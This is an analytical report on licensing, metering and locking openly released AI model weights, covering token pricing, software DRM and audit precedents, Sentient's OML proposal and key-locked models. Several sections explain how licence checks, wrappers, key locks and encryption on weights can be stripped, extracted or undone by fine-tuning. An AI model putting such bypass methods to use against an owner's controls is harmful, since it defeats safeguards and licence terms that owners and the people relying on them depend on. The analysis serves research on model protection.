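# Licensing and metering the use of openly distributed AI model weights without obfuscation

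## Open weights and the problem of charging for their use

Some AI developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, which lets them count every use and bill for it. Others publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can run a copy. These developers usually learn little more than that someone downloaded a file. Licensing and metering of open weights is an attempt to narrow this difference. The owner distributes the weights in a form that people can read and change, but still sets conditions on their use, counts it and charges for it.

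### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies what to multiply and add, and in what order. The weights are numbers used in those calculations. They start out more or less random, and during training a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as a set of files.

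Running a trained model is called inference. In a language model, software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through the layers of the architecture, multiplying by the weights, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Inference doesn't alter the weights, so even after a million queries the files are identical to the ones the user downloaded and contain no record of how much they have been used.

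Fine-tuning alters a model's weights. Someone who has the model trains it further on new examples, such as legal drafts or text in a language the original handles badly, and gets a modified copy. This takes far less computation than the original training, and other people can fine-tune the copy in turn.

Weights also need separate software to run and manage them, as the law firm Cooley points out in *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies. A usage counter would have to be built into that software, and whoever holds the weights chooses which software to use.

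Open weights are weights that others can download and run on their own machines, regardless of the licence terms. The term is broader than open source. Bengio and colleagues class Meta's Llama models as open-weight but note that their restrictive licences usually keep them from counting as open source. In data from April 2025, the OECD found that open-weight models made up over half of the commercially available models it tracked.

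### A million queries, as the owner sees them

Suppose a company's website assistant answers a million customer queries, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, using V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company can buy access on DeepSeek's servers or download the weights, which DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence without requiring payment, as the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reported in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026).

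If the company buys access, it sends each query to DeepSeek through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. DeepSeek runs the model, returns the answer and counts the tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* in September 2026 listed V4-Pro at $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens in peak hours, and half as much at other times. Leaving aside a discount for repeated input, the million queries cost $3,300 at peak rates ($1,320 for input and $1,980 for output) or $1,650 off-peak. DeepSeek deducts the charge from the customer's prepaid balance. It also receives the text of every query and can change the model or close the account.

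If the company downloads the weights instead, it probably gets them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says that the server counts a download each time it receives a request for one of certain files, by default a small configuration file, and that the user's machine sends nothing else. Owners on a paid plan can see daily totals, but these include repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. A more expensive add-on lists each request with its time, country and a scrambled form of the user's identity or internet address. DeepSeek might learn from this when someone in Germany downloaded V4-Pro, but the records would not show the million queries, and DeepSeek would earn nothing from them. If the company copied the files from a business partner, the records would not show that it had obtained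 them.

In a third arrangement, the company buys its answers from a host, which downloads the model, runs it on its own processors and sells tokens under its own name. The host can count tokens as exactly as DeepSeek can, since every query passes through its machines, but the model's owner does not see that count. This has become a commercial problem. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage in August 2026. The points still open included which usage data Moonshot would receive and how anyone would audit the number of tokens sold, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.

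### What owners and users want

The owner's most obvious motive is revenue. The Next Web reported in *China's free AI models may not stay free, Goldman says* that Chinese laboratories earn almost nothing when other firms host their open-weight models. The Moonshot talks are one response to this problem.

Owners also want credit. In March 2026 Cursor, a maker of programming tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed it and found Kimi's name in plain text. Cursor then confirmed the origin. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest went into Cursor's own training.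 Counting queries does not settle how much credit or money an owner should get for contributing that share of a model.

An owner may also want to forbid certain uses of its model, for safety or business reasons. It can refuse them while the model runs only on its own server, but it permanently loses that power once it publishes the weights. Bengio and colleagues observe that nobody can recall the copies already made, even if a site takes the model down, and that users can remove a model's safeguards much more easily when they hold the weights.

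Users have several reasons for wanting readable weights on their own machines. The most common is privacy, since a hospital or bank that runs the model itself need not send records to anyone. A local copy also stays available and unchanged if the supplier alters or withdraws its product, and a user who can read the weights can test the model closely and fine-tune it. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, backed by technology companies, makes a similar case for avoiding dependence on a single provider. Those companies have commercial interests in the matter. Axios remarked in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that how a company makes money can help predict its position, and Nvidia sells the chips that local users need. But Cooley, writing for users, also counts control over data as a principal advantage. The disadvantages it lists are the work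 of securing and maintaining the system and the frequent lack of a supplier who will pay if the output causes a legal claim.

### Digital rights management and obfuscation

Owners of films, books and software have long faced a similar problem, and many have used digital rights management (DRM), technology that ties the use of a digital work to its owner's permission. For example, a bookseller encrypts an e-book so that only its own reading app can open it. A design program contacts its maker's server when it starts, and closes if the subscription has lapsed. The equivalent for a model would be software that requires a permission token, a signed message from the owner authorising one particular query, before it runs the model.

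This kind of DRM works only as long as the user cannot get at the part that does the checking. Someone who has the weights in plain form and can read the software around them can remove the token check and keep the model. The traditional remedy is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program or model so that it works as before but its parts are hard to understand or separate. A programmer might scramble the order of the instructions, give everything meaningless names, and build the licence check into calculations the program needs. The owner of a model would try to entangle the check with the computation that produces the answers.

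Obfuscation that keeps users from finding the licence check makes it just as hard for them to understand or adapt the rest of the model. It protects the owner by taking away much of what users wanted from open weights. This report therefore examines what an owner can still license and meter if it leaves the weights readable.

### The OML proposal

Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls), has named the question and partly answered it. Sandeep Nailwal, Pramod Viswanath and Himanshu Tyagi founded the company in January 2024. It raised $85 million in its first large funding round, according to Wamda's *UAE's Sentient Labs secures $85 million Seed round* (2024). In Entrepreneur India's *AI Platform Sentient Secures USD 85 Mn Funding* (2024), Joey Krug, a partner at the investor Founders Fund, said the firm backed Sentient because anyone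 could copy models without paying, which discouraged people from building open ones.

In Sentient's white paper of September 2024, Cheng, Contente and colleagues introduced *OML*, short for "open, monetizable, loyal". They call a model open if it runs on the user's machine and the owner cannot tamper with it after publication. It is monetizable if it works well only on inputs that the owner has authorised in return for payment. It is loyal if the owner can withhold approval from uses that the owner considers unsafe or unethical. Sentient's launch account, Finch and the Sentient Team's *OML and the Sentient Protocol* (2024), summarised the first two properties as local use with remote tracking and payment.

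The white paper is partly a manifesto, with a good deal about breaking a few companies' hold on AI. Later versions are more technical. A timeline in the slides of Cheng (2025), also titled *OML*, lists talks and poster sessions on the work during 2025, and its acceptance that September by a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The workshop was about preventing unauthorised use of knowledge from language models.

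The revised version of Cheng, Contente and colleagues' *OML* (2024) offers formal definitions. The ideal OML model resembles a compiled program in that people can download and run it, but its inner workings stay protected. Cheng says that "open" means open access instead of open weights. A model that fully met the definition would therefore not have readable weights.

In OML 1.0, the version the group built, the owner trains fingerprints into the model and then publishes the weights. Fingerprints are secret queries with expected responses that identify the model. To make hosts pay, the owner relies on a signed licence, reports of use, a deposit and audits. Cheng describes this as OML without loyalty, because a dishonest host can use the model without paying until an auditor catches it. The white paper calls the resulting protection "next-day security".

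The group has a commercial interest in this work. Six of the paper's twelve authors, including the three founders, list the Sentient Foundation as an affiliation, and the company raised its money on the prospect of making open models earn money. Their measurements of how well fingerprints hold up deserve the same caution as any supplier's tests of its own product, and attacks by outsiders are better evidence.

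### Preventing, counting and detecting

Discussions of OML, and of model licensing generally, easily run together three aims that need different tools.

Preventing unlicensed use means that the model gives no useful answer unless the owner has agreed beforehand. The OML papers call this property loyalty. Cheng argues that high-risk uses require it, since a later penalty does not undo a harmful answer.

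Counting use means accurately measuring how much a model is used, which in the example above is a million queries, or 1.5 billion tokens. An owner that charges by the query needs this count, but one that sells each copy at a flat price does not. Counting is separate from preventing unauthorized use. An honest host can accurately count queries to a model that has no technical restrictions on its use, while a program that requires a licence key once a year can keep out people without a key but does not count queries.

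Detecting unreported use means discovering that a host served more than the 600,000 queries it declared, or that a company that declared none is running the model. Detection can prove a breach without showing how large it is. If an auditor sends one test query and finds it missing from the host's reports, the host has broken the licence, but it may have hidden that one query or 400,000. The auditor also needs some way to reach the model. Composer 2 was detected through traffic that an outsider could inspect, and a public chatbot will answer an auditor who poses as a customer. An auditor has neither kind of access to a firm that runs the weights on its own premises for its own staff, and Cheng lists private use among the cases OML 1.0 does not catch.

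## How software licences are enforced, and what carries over to weights

Companies that sell software for customers to run on their own premises had to deal with private use they could not see long before anyone published model weights. Some of their remedies put a check inside the program and work only if the customer cannot find and remove it. Others leave the program unchanged and rely on a contract, the customer's records and the threat of a lawsuit. Only the contractual remedies carry over directly to readable weights.

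### Checks inside the program

Vendors ship most commercial programs as compiled code and keep the source code to themselves. A compiler turns source code, which programmers write and people can read, into machine instructions, which people can follow only with great effort. A programmer with the source code could remove a licence check by deleting a few lines and recompiling. Without it, someone has to step through the instructions one at a time, find the one that decides whether the program continues, and change it. Obfuscation makes that search longer.

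The simplest check is a product key. The installer applies a formula to the key that the customer types in, and continues if the result fits. All of this happens on the customer's machine, so a thousand people can share one key. Activation addresses this by having the program combine the key with serial numbers from the machine's hardware and send the result to the vendor's server, which checks whether the key is already in use elsewhere. But the program on the customer's machine still has to act on the server's reply, and someone who alters the program can make it run regardless of that reply.

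A machine-locked licence works without a network connection. The vendor issues a cryptographically signed file that names one computer, and the customer cannot edit the file without invalidating the signature. Each time the program starts, it verifies the signature and checks that it is running on the named computer. The signature protects the licence file but not the program, so only the difficulty of reading compiled code keeps the customer from removing the check.

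Dongles are small devices that plug into the computer. With the simplest ones, the program checks for the device and stops if it is missing, but an attacker can remove that check like any other. Better dongles hold a decryption key or carry out part of the program's work, so removing the check leaves the program incomplete. The equivalent for a model would keep some of the weights, or some of the calculation, inside the device, so the customer would no longer have the whole model in readable form.

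Licence servers suit a firm with, say, 200 engineers and 50 paid seats. The vendor's server software runs on the firm's network. Each copy of the program requests a seat when it starts and returns it when it closes, and the server refuses requests while all 50 seats are in use. The server counts simultaneous users but doesn't measure what they do. The seat limit fails if someone changes the program to start without a seat.

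Passive metering records which programs run, for how long and for whom, without blocking anything. Some vendors bill by use through a counter built into the program, which must be compiled to keep the customer from removing the counter. In other cases, the customer's IT department keeps a log. The department can delete entries, so the vendor depends on the contract and on other records that would expose a false log. An owner of readable weights can ask customers to keep such a log, but cannot rely on a built-in counter because customers could remove it.

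### Audits by the vendor

In a software audit, the vendor or an accounting firm lists the copies a customer has installed, or the people who use them, and compares the list with the licences the customer bought. The customer pays for any shortfall. Nothing physically prevents the customer from installing extra copies, but the legal risks and the chance of exposure deter it. Refusing an audit breaches the contract, falsifying records can turn a billing dispute into a fraud case, and any employee who knows about the extra copies may disclose them. Audits and these deterrents apply whether or not the customer can read or change the program.

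Audits are common among large customers. Flexera's *State of IT Asset Management Report 2026* surveyed 512 people who manage their organisations' software and hardware, and 48% said a vendor had audited them in the past year. Flexera also reported, in *Only 31% of Organizations Have Visibility into AI Software as Spend Surges* (2026), that 44% had spent over $1 million on audits in three years. Microsoft was the most frequent auditor, at 64% of respondents over three years, and Oracle's share rose from 24% to 38% in one year, according to Channel Insider's *Flexera Report Finds AI Spend Rising as ITAM Visibility Lags*. Flexera sells software for managing licences, so it gains from making audits look threatening. Its respondents also work at organisations large enough to employ such specialists, and vendors probably audit small firms less often.

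In Flexera's survey, only 36% of respondents said their organisation had a complete view of its own technology. This matters for any scheme based on records, because even an honest customer will report the wrong number if it doesn't know what it is running.

### Unreal Engine

Unreal Engine, a system for building and running video games and other 3D scenes, is the closest precedent for charging for readable weights. Its maker, Epic Games, gives licensees the source code and lets them change it, but still collects a royalty. The *Unreal® Engine End User License Agreement* is meant to keep the readable code among people who have accepted the contract. A studio may share the code only with others licensed for the same version, apart from excerpts of up to 30 lines for public discussion, and the games it sells may contain the engine only in compiled form.

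Epic's standard royalty is 5% of a product's worldwide gross revenue. Epic charges nothing on the first $1 million of a product's lifetime revenue, for any quarter in which the product earns less than $10,000, or on sales through Epic's own store. The rate falls to 3.5% for games released on that store no later than on rival stores. *Epic Games touts Epic Games Store growth in 2026* (GamesBeat, 2026) also describes this discount. Gross revenue is what players pay, before the store takes its share, so a studio owes 50 cents on a $10 game in Apple's store even if Apple keeps $3.

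Suppose a studio sells 200,000 copies of a game at $20 each through other companies' stores, for $4 million in all. It owes Epic 5% of the $3 million above the threshold, which is $150,000, or $105,000 at the lower rate. Epic relies on the studio to report its own revenue. The studio files a release form before the game goes on sale, then reports its revenue and pays within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Epic provides a form for licensees to calculate their royalty, and GamesMarket reported that Epic moved this reporting to an online portal from the first quarter of 2025.

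The studio must also keep records detailed enough for someone to check its figures. Epic may send an independent auditor, with notice, at most once every twelve months, and pays for the audit unless it reveals a shortfall of more than 5%. If the studio in the example had paid $145,000, it would be 3.3% short and Epic would pay for the audit. If it had paid $140,000, it would be 6.7% short and the studio would have to pay for the audit as well as the missing royalty. An underpayment costs the studio nothing if no one audits it.

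Epic can do without a technical check partly because a commercial game is hard to hide. It is sold publicly, its credits must name the engine, and stores keep their own sales figures. The game also contains the engine's compiled code, which a specialist could recognise. Because the royalty is based on revenue, Epic doesn't have to count anything on players' machines or work out how much of a game's success is due to the engine. Epic has kept these terms, which suggests that enough studios pay to make them worthwhile, but this doesn't show how many under-report.

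A store can also simplify licensing for the developers who sell through it. Under Meta's *Unreal Engine Royalty Payment Program*, developers who opt in owe Epic nothing on their first $5 million of revenue from Meta's virtual-reality software store. Moonshot's talks with three large cloud companies are similar because a deal with one cloud company covers all of its customers.

Epic has a different rule for film studios, carmakers and other firms that use the engine without selling software that contains it. A rendered video includes no engine code and carries no royalty. Instead, Epic charges these firms $1,850 a year for each person who works with the engine, if the firm has earned more than $1 million in the past twelve months. Epic has less outside evidence of what these firms owe. Each user needs an account, but the evidence of how many designers actually use the engine is mostly in the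 firm's own records. A bank that runs a model for its staff is more like these customers than like a game studio.

### Unity's charge for each installation

In September 2023 Unity, the maker of a rival game engine, announced a usage charge called the Runtime Fee. It would be due each time someone installed a game built with the engine, once the game had passed certain installation and revenue thresholds, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Unity cancels Runtime Fee*. The fee was to start in January 2024. Many developers organised a boycott within days of the announcement, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Unity’s Runtime Fee is dead*.

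The main complaint was that studios could not predict what they would owe. GamesMarket singled out small companies and makers of free-to-play games, which cost nothing to install and earn money from the minority of players who buy extras. For example, if 10 million people installed such a game and 2% of them spent $5 each, the studio would earn $1 million, and a fee of 10 cents per installation would take all of it. Under Epic's terms, the same studio would owe nothing. A studio also cannot easily check a vendor's count of installations, because they happen on players' devices, whereas its sales appear in its own books.

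Later in September 2023, Unity limited the fee to customers on its two most expensive plans and exempted existing games, Video Games Chronicle reported. A year later, in *A message to our community*, Unity's chief executive cancelled the fee for all games customers with immediate effect (Bromberg, 2024). Unity went back to charging per seat, and that October it deleted the fee from its terms (Unity, 2024). It also promised that customers could keep the old terms for as long as they stayed on the version they had. Epic's agreement has a similar provision.

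Charging by use can still work. DeepSeek and its competitors bill by the token, and their customers can look up the price beforehand and check the bill against their own logs. Unity chose a unit that had little connection with what its customers earned and that they could not easily verify, and it first announced the fee for games that studios had already built. An owner that wants to meter its weights would have to avoid all three mistakes.

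### How many users comply

The best-known figures on unlicensed software come from BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Adobe. BSA (2018) reported that 37% of the software installed on personal computers was unlicensed. Its survey, conducted with the market research firm IDC, drew nearly 23,000 responses from consumers, employees and IT managers. The results help BSA argue for stricter enforcement.

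No one counted unlicensed copies directly. As BSA's *Methodology* explains, IDC multiplied the number of computers that received software in 2017 by the average number of programs on each, which it took from the surveys. It then estimated the legitimate copies by dividing the value of software sales by an average price that allowed for free programs. The remainder was the unlicensed software:

unlicensed share = (installed copies − legitimate copies) ÷ installed copies

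The unlicensed share is calculated by subtraction, so small errors in the estimates can change it a lot. Suppose a country has 10 million installed copies and software sales of $315 million. At an average price of $50, 6.3 million copies are legitimate and 37% are unlicensed. If the true average is $45, 7 million copies are legitimate and the unlicensed share drops to 30%.

BSA's estimates of financial losses are weaker still. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed an earlier BSA survey that put the American piracy rate at 20% and the loss in 2008 at $9 billion. Experts GAO interviewed doubted BSA's assumption that each unlicensed copy replaced a sale, and questioned how it extended the results to countries it had not surveyed. GAO also cited a survey of American students that found five music downloads displaced about one purchase.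 At that ratio the $9 billion loss would be $1.8 billion, though students downloading albums may be a poor guide to firms copying business software. BSA has since revised its method and now reports a "commercial value" for unlicensed copies, but it still values each one at the average price.

Even with these doubts, BSA's figures suggest that unlicensed use remained common despite product keys, activation and audits. They don't show how well any one of these tools works, and they cover programs on personal computers but not on servers, where a firm would normally run a large model.

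### What DRM earns

Economists have studied two cases in which copy protection ended for some products before others. In one, crackers broke the protection on video games that used Denuvo, a commercial product that makes a game's licence check hard to remove. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. His paper in *Entertainment Computing* compares games whose protection was broken early with games whose protection held.

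In Volckmann's study of games protected by Denuvo, cracked games earned 15% less on average over the first twelve weeks, with a median loss of 20%, as heise online's *Games* reported. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives a loss of 20% for a crack in the first week and 5% for one after six weeks. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks, because games then earned so little that a crack hardly mattered. He found no sign that expensive or well-liked games were cracked sooner, which makes the comparison fairer. But Steam doesn't publish sales, so he had to estimate them from user reviews and player counts. And since every game in the sample had Denuvo, the study could not measure how many buyers the protection itself put off.

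Record companies gave up DRM on music voluntarily. EMI removed it from its whole catalogue in 2007, and the other three major companies had followed by 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) uses this delay to compare changes in sales of similar EMI and non-EMI albums, using monthly figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists. The later journal version reports that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10% overall and by 40% for lower-selling albums, with no gain for top sellers.

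Zhang argues that sharing helped people discover music they would not otherwise have heard. Some artists had albums with both EMI and another company, and when EMI dropped DRM, sales of their lesser-known albums with the other company rose too. Those albums still had DRM, so the increase could not have come from better files. The difference between obscure and popular albums is better supported than the 10% average, because it rests on comparisons within EMI's catalogue, while the average could reflect something else EMI did at the time.

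The two results are compatible. Copy protection raised revenue from new games, which sell mostly in their first weeks, and reduced sales of little-known albums. Perhaps the owner of a famous new model would lose more from unpaid copies, while an unknown laboratory would gain more from free circulation. But both studies concern consumers, whom vendors could not audit individually. An owner of weights would expect most of its revenue from hosting companies, which have accounts, customers and assets, so a contract is easier to enforce against them.

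### How weights differ from programs

The game publisher in Volckmann's study shipped its check as part of the program that players needed. Weights, however, are a data file that any compatible program can run, so a user can avoid the owner's activation check or usage counter without cracking anything. Someone who can edit the weights can remove even a check built into them. Like Epic, the owner must rely on a contract and whatever evidence it can collect.

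Fine-tuning makes that evidence harder to collect. A licence on weights can cover fine-tuned copies, just as Epic's agreement expressly covers modified versions of Unreal Engine. But a studio that modifies the engine usually leaves most of the code unchanged, while fine-tuning may slightly shift a very large number of the weights. It can also change how the model answers the questions an auditor would use to recognise it.

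Finally, a host sells its customers only the text a model produces. That text contains no weights, just as a rendered film contains no engine code, whereas a game includes a compiled copy of the engine that Epic could examine. Epic exempts rendered films from royalties and instead charges by the number of people who make them. A host may have no users to count, because software can send the queries. The owner of the weights therefore has to base its charge on the host's revenue or on the number of queries, and both figures come from the host's own records.

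## Why a licence check in readable weights can be removed, and what hiding them changes

The simplest licence check for a model is a wrapper, a small program that takes a query and a permission token and runs the model only if the token is valid. A user who can read and edit the files can delete the wrapper and run the model without it. Researchers have also tried to build the check into the weights, with limited success, and the designs that best resist removal do so by hiding the weights.

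### Removing a wrapper

Suppose an owner distributes three files: the weights, a description of the architecture and the wrapper. Before each query, the user's software calculates a hash, a short string of digits that is practically unique to that query, and sends it to the owner. The owner signs the hash with a secret key and returns the signature as the token. The wrapper contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. It works in three steps:

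1. Calculate the hash of the query.
2. Use the public key to check that the token is the owner's signature on that hash.
3. If it is, pass the query to the model. Otherwise stop.

The user has almost no chance of inventing a valid token, and a token for one query won't work for another. But the user can open the wrapper in a text editor, delete step 2 and make step 3 pass on every query. They can also ignore the wrapper and load the other two files into ordinary inference software. Either way, the model answers as it does for paying users, because its weights are the same. Cheng and colleagues call this design naive and insecure, since an attacker can easily find the check and remove it.

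Cheng and colleagues also describe a way to mix the check into the model's arithmetic. Many models use a function called ReLU, max(v, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The altered version is max(v, 1 − c), where c is 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it isn't. With a valid token, the values −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 3. Without one they become 1, 1 and 3, and these errors, repeated across layers, ruin the answer. This would defeat someone who only deletes the wrapper. But a user who can read the code will see where c enters and can set it to 1 everywhere, which restores the original model. They therefore add obfuscation to keep attackers from finding c.

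An owner might instead encrypt the weights and have each token unlock them for one query. But a model's multiplications need the actual values of the weights, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, so the software has to decrypt them before it can answer. A user who controls the machine can pay for one query, copy the decrypted weights from memory and never pay again.

### What a secure design has to achieve

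Cheng and colleagues define the goal formally. Write M for the original model, L for the version the owner distributes, x for a query and p for a token. The owner makes the token from its secret key and h(x), which can be a hash of the query or some other summary of it. Three tolerances describe how well L works:

- With a valid token, L's answer must stay close to M's: dist(L(x, p), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility.
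- With an invalid token p′, it must be far off: dist(L(x, p′), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.
- L must not be much slower than M: time(L) ≤ (1 + ε_overhead) × time(M).

Here dist measures the difference between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tolerances are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.1, an authorised answer can be off by at most 1% of the scale, an unauthorised one must be off by more than half of it, and an answer that used to take 10 seconds can take at most 11. The second condition covers only tokens that are far enough from any valid one, and a fourth number, k, sets how far. That makes sense for a lock based on a secret phrase, where a near miss might partly work, but a digital signature doesn't need this allowance because one wrong digit makes it invalid.

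The wrapper easily meets all three conditions. It returns either the original answer or none, and checking a signature takes a tiny fraction of the time a large model takes to answer. So the tolerances describe a product that works for honest users, and the definition needs something else to deal with attackers.

Cheng and colleagues add two games. In both, the attacker has all of L, including its architecture and parameters, and can get valid tokens for N queries of their choice. In the extraction game, the attacker tries to build a model that needs no tokens, and wins if that model answers a fresh query within ε_utility of M. In the forgery game, the attacker receives a fresh query and must produce a token that makes L answer it properly. A design is secure if no attacker with limited computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning either game. The wrapper is secure against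 forgery if its signature scheme is sound, but an attacker can win the extraction game even when N is zero, because deleting the check leaves M itself.

### No perfect security against unlimited queries

The first of three theorems in the OML paper concerns an attacker with unlimited time and unlimited authorised queries. If the number of possible queries is finite, the attacker can obtain the answer to every one and store them in a table, which then replaces the model. Otherwise the attacker collects answers to N random queries and trains a copy on them. Learning theory limits the copy's average error:

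average error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / N)

C is a constant and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The pseudo-dimension d measures how flexible the attacker's family of candidate models is, roughly by how many separate outputs it can be made to fit. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows. The formula assumes that the family includes the original model, which is reasonable if the attacker knows the architecture.

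This theorem is less discouraging for owners than it sounds, because nobody could fill in the table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible queries of just ten tokens. The argument also applies equally to a model that never leaves the owner's server, since the attacker uses only its answers and doesn't need readable files. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) similarly notes that methods for running a model privately can hide the weights, but not whatever the answers reveal about them.

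### A construction from ideal obfuscation

The second theorem describes a design that would work if cryptographers could supply indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator of this kind rewrites programs so that, given two programs of the same size that always produce the same outputs, no feasible test can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. Cheng and colleagues begin with a wrapper that returns useless noise instead of stopping:

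C(x, p) = M(x) if p is the owner's signature on h(x), and noise otherwise

The owner obfuscates all of C, including the model, and publishes the result. Cheng and colleagues state that an attacker with realistic computing power can neither forge tokens nor extract a working model that lacks the check.

The argument about forgery is sound if h gives different queries different values. An attacker who found a token that unlocked a new query would then have forged the owner's signature, which a secure signature scheme rules out. If h recorded only the topic, a token for one tax question would unlock every other tax question. Cheng and colleagues don't list this condition on h, but a standard hash function satisfies it for practical purposes.

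The argument about extraction has a gap. It compares C with a second program that computes the same thing but has the check built into the model. If an attacker has a method that strips the check from the obfuscated version of C, the method must also work on the obfuscated version of the second program, since nobody can tell the two apart. Cheng and colleagues regard this as a contradiction because separating the check from the model is "obfuscated by construction" in the second program, but that is what they need to prove. An obfuscator can meet its definition even if the method works on both programs.

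A simple model shows that the theorem can't hold as stated. Suppose M predicts a score by multiplying each of ten measurements by a weight and adding the results to a constant. An attacker who gets authorised answers to 11 suitably varied queries has 11 equations in 11 unknowns, and can solve them for all ten weights and the constant however M is obfuscated. The theorem therefore needs either a limit on the number of answers or an assumption that M is hard to learn from them.

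The theorem would be correct if it also assumed that some program with the same size and function as C resists removal of the check. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if such a program exists, the obfuscated version of C resists removal too. Whether one exists for a given language model is an open question. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can hide everything except the inputs and outputs for every program.

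Cheng and colleagues offer the construction only as a theoretical reference point. Current implementations are far from able to handle a model. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with the research team Machina iO, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 bits of input can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. PSE's *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap, set a target of 64 bits of input for the third quarter of 2026 and put the overall work at 10% complete. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, so the token would exceed that target even before the user's prompt was added. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) removed one computationally demanding step from the process, but an encryption scheme inside it still accounts for most of the computation.

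### How many answers an attacker needs

The third theorem turns the formula for the copy's error around. To get the average error down to ε, with a chance δ of failure, it is enough for the attacker to have

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorised answers, where C is again a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner has to keep each attacker below a number of this order.

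That conclusion is correct, but staying below the number doesn't make the model safe. The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for copying, and an attacker may need far fewer. For the model with ten measurements, d is 11. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and C = 1, the formula gives about 156,000 answers, whereas solving the equations takes 11. The formula is often too high for other models too. For yes-or-no classification, Cheng and colleagues note that the number grows roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which makes a hundredfold difference at ε = 0.01.

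This matters because they use the same reasoning to set prices. In a mixed design they call Melange, the owner hides some layers of the model with encryption or trusted hardware and obfuscates the others. An attacker then has to learn the hidden layers from paid answers, at a cost of

price per query × number of queries + cost of training

Cheng and colleagues describe this as a provable minimum that the owner controls. If the owner of the ten-measurement model charged one cent per answer and relied on the formula, it would expect a theft to cost at least $1,560, but the theft would actually cost 11 cents. Learning theory has true minimums, but they apply to the hardest model in a family, and the one an owner sells may be much easier to learn.

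The theorem also leaves out something that helps the owner. It counts the answers needed but not the computing needed to find the best-fitting copy, which could be enormous for a large neural network. But someone copying a language model usually wants a useful product, not a near-perfect replica, and can start from another open model. At the DeepSeek prices in the earlier example, a million answers to learn from would cost at most $3,300. None of this protects readable weights, because their holder doesn't need to learn from the answers.

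### Models trained to need a key

An owner can train the model to behave well only when the user supplies a key, rather than add a check to a finished model. *Identity Lock* (2025) does this with a "wake word", such as a name the user has to address. The owner fine-tunes the model on two sets of examples made from the same data, one with the wake word in the prompts and good answers, and one with no wake word and refusals. The resulting model has no separate check for a user to delete.

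A wake word is a password, though, so one customer can share it with everyone else. A host could also have its software add the word to every query. The word works for any number of queries, so the owner learns nothing about use and can't charge by the query. *Locket* (2025) avoids shared passwords. It locks individual abilities, such as mathematics, with adapters (small sets of additional weights), and an authorisation module decides which adapters apply to each user. In its tests, these locks held up better than password locks against prompts designed to trick the model. But a user with all the files could presumably leave the adapters out, so the method suits a hosted service better than a downloadable model.

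Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, combined training with a scrambling step. Extra code scrambles the model's internal numbers just before the model turns them into words, and reverses the scrambling only with the right key, so that the model answers normally. Khan tested this on two small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). On a summarisation test, the Llama model scored 0.257 with the key and zero without it. The lock slowed the model from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second, so each answer took 70% longer, an ε_overhead of 0.7 in the OML definition.

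The tests used only 20 examples per task, but the results without a key are so bad that a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion. The more serious limit, which Khan states, is that the scheme requires that nobody can bypass the scrambling code and that a trusted service handles the keys. In normal operation, the software responds to a request without a key by returning a fixed message, without running the model. Someone with the files can delete that rule and the scrambling code, just as they could remove a wrapper. The model would still be trained to refuse, but further training might undo that.

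These locks are generally vulnerable to further training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, examined locked models after the kind of fine-tuning that firms do routinely. With earlier locking methods, users without a key still got 76–93% accuracy from the fine-tuned models. The developers of those methods had mostly assumed that nobody would change the model after release, which makes little sense for open weights.

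Wang and colleagues propose a much more effective lock. They find a small set of weights that the model depends on heavily, set them to zero in the distributed file and keep the original values as the key. They also confine all later updates to those weights, so the rest of the file never changes and the lock stays in place. On CIFAR-100, a test in which a model sorts images into 100 categories, accuracy without the key was 1.02%, about the same as guessing, compared with up to 87% for earlier locks.

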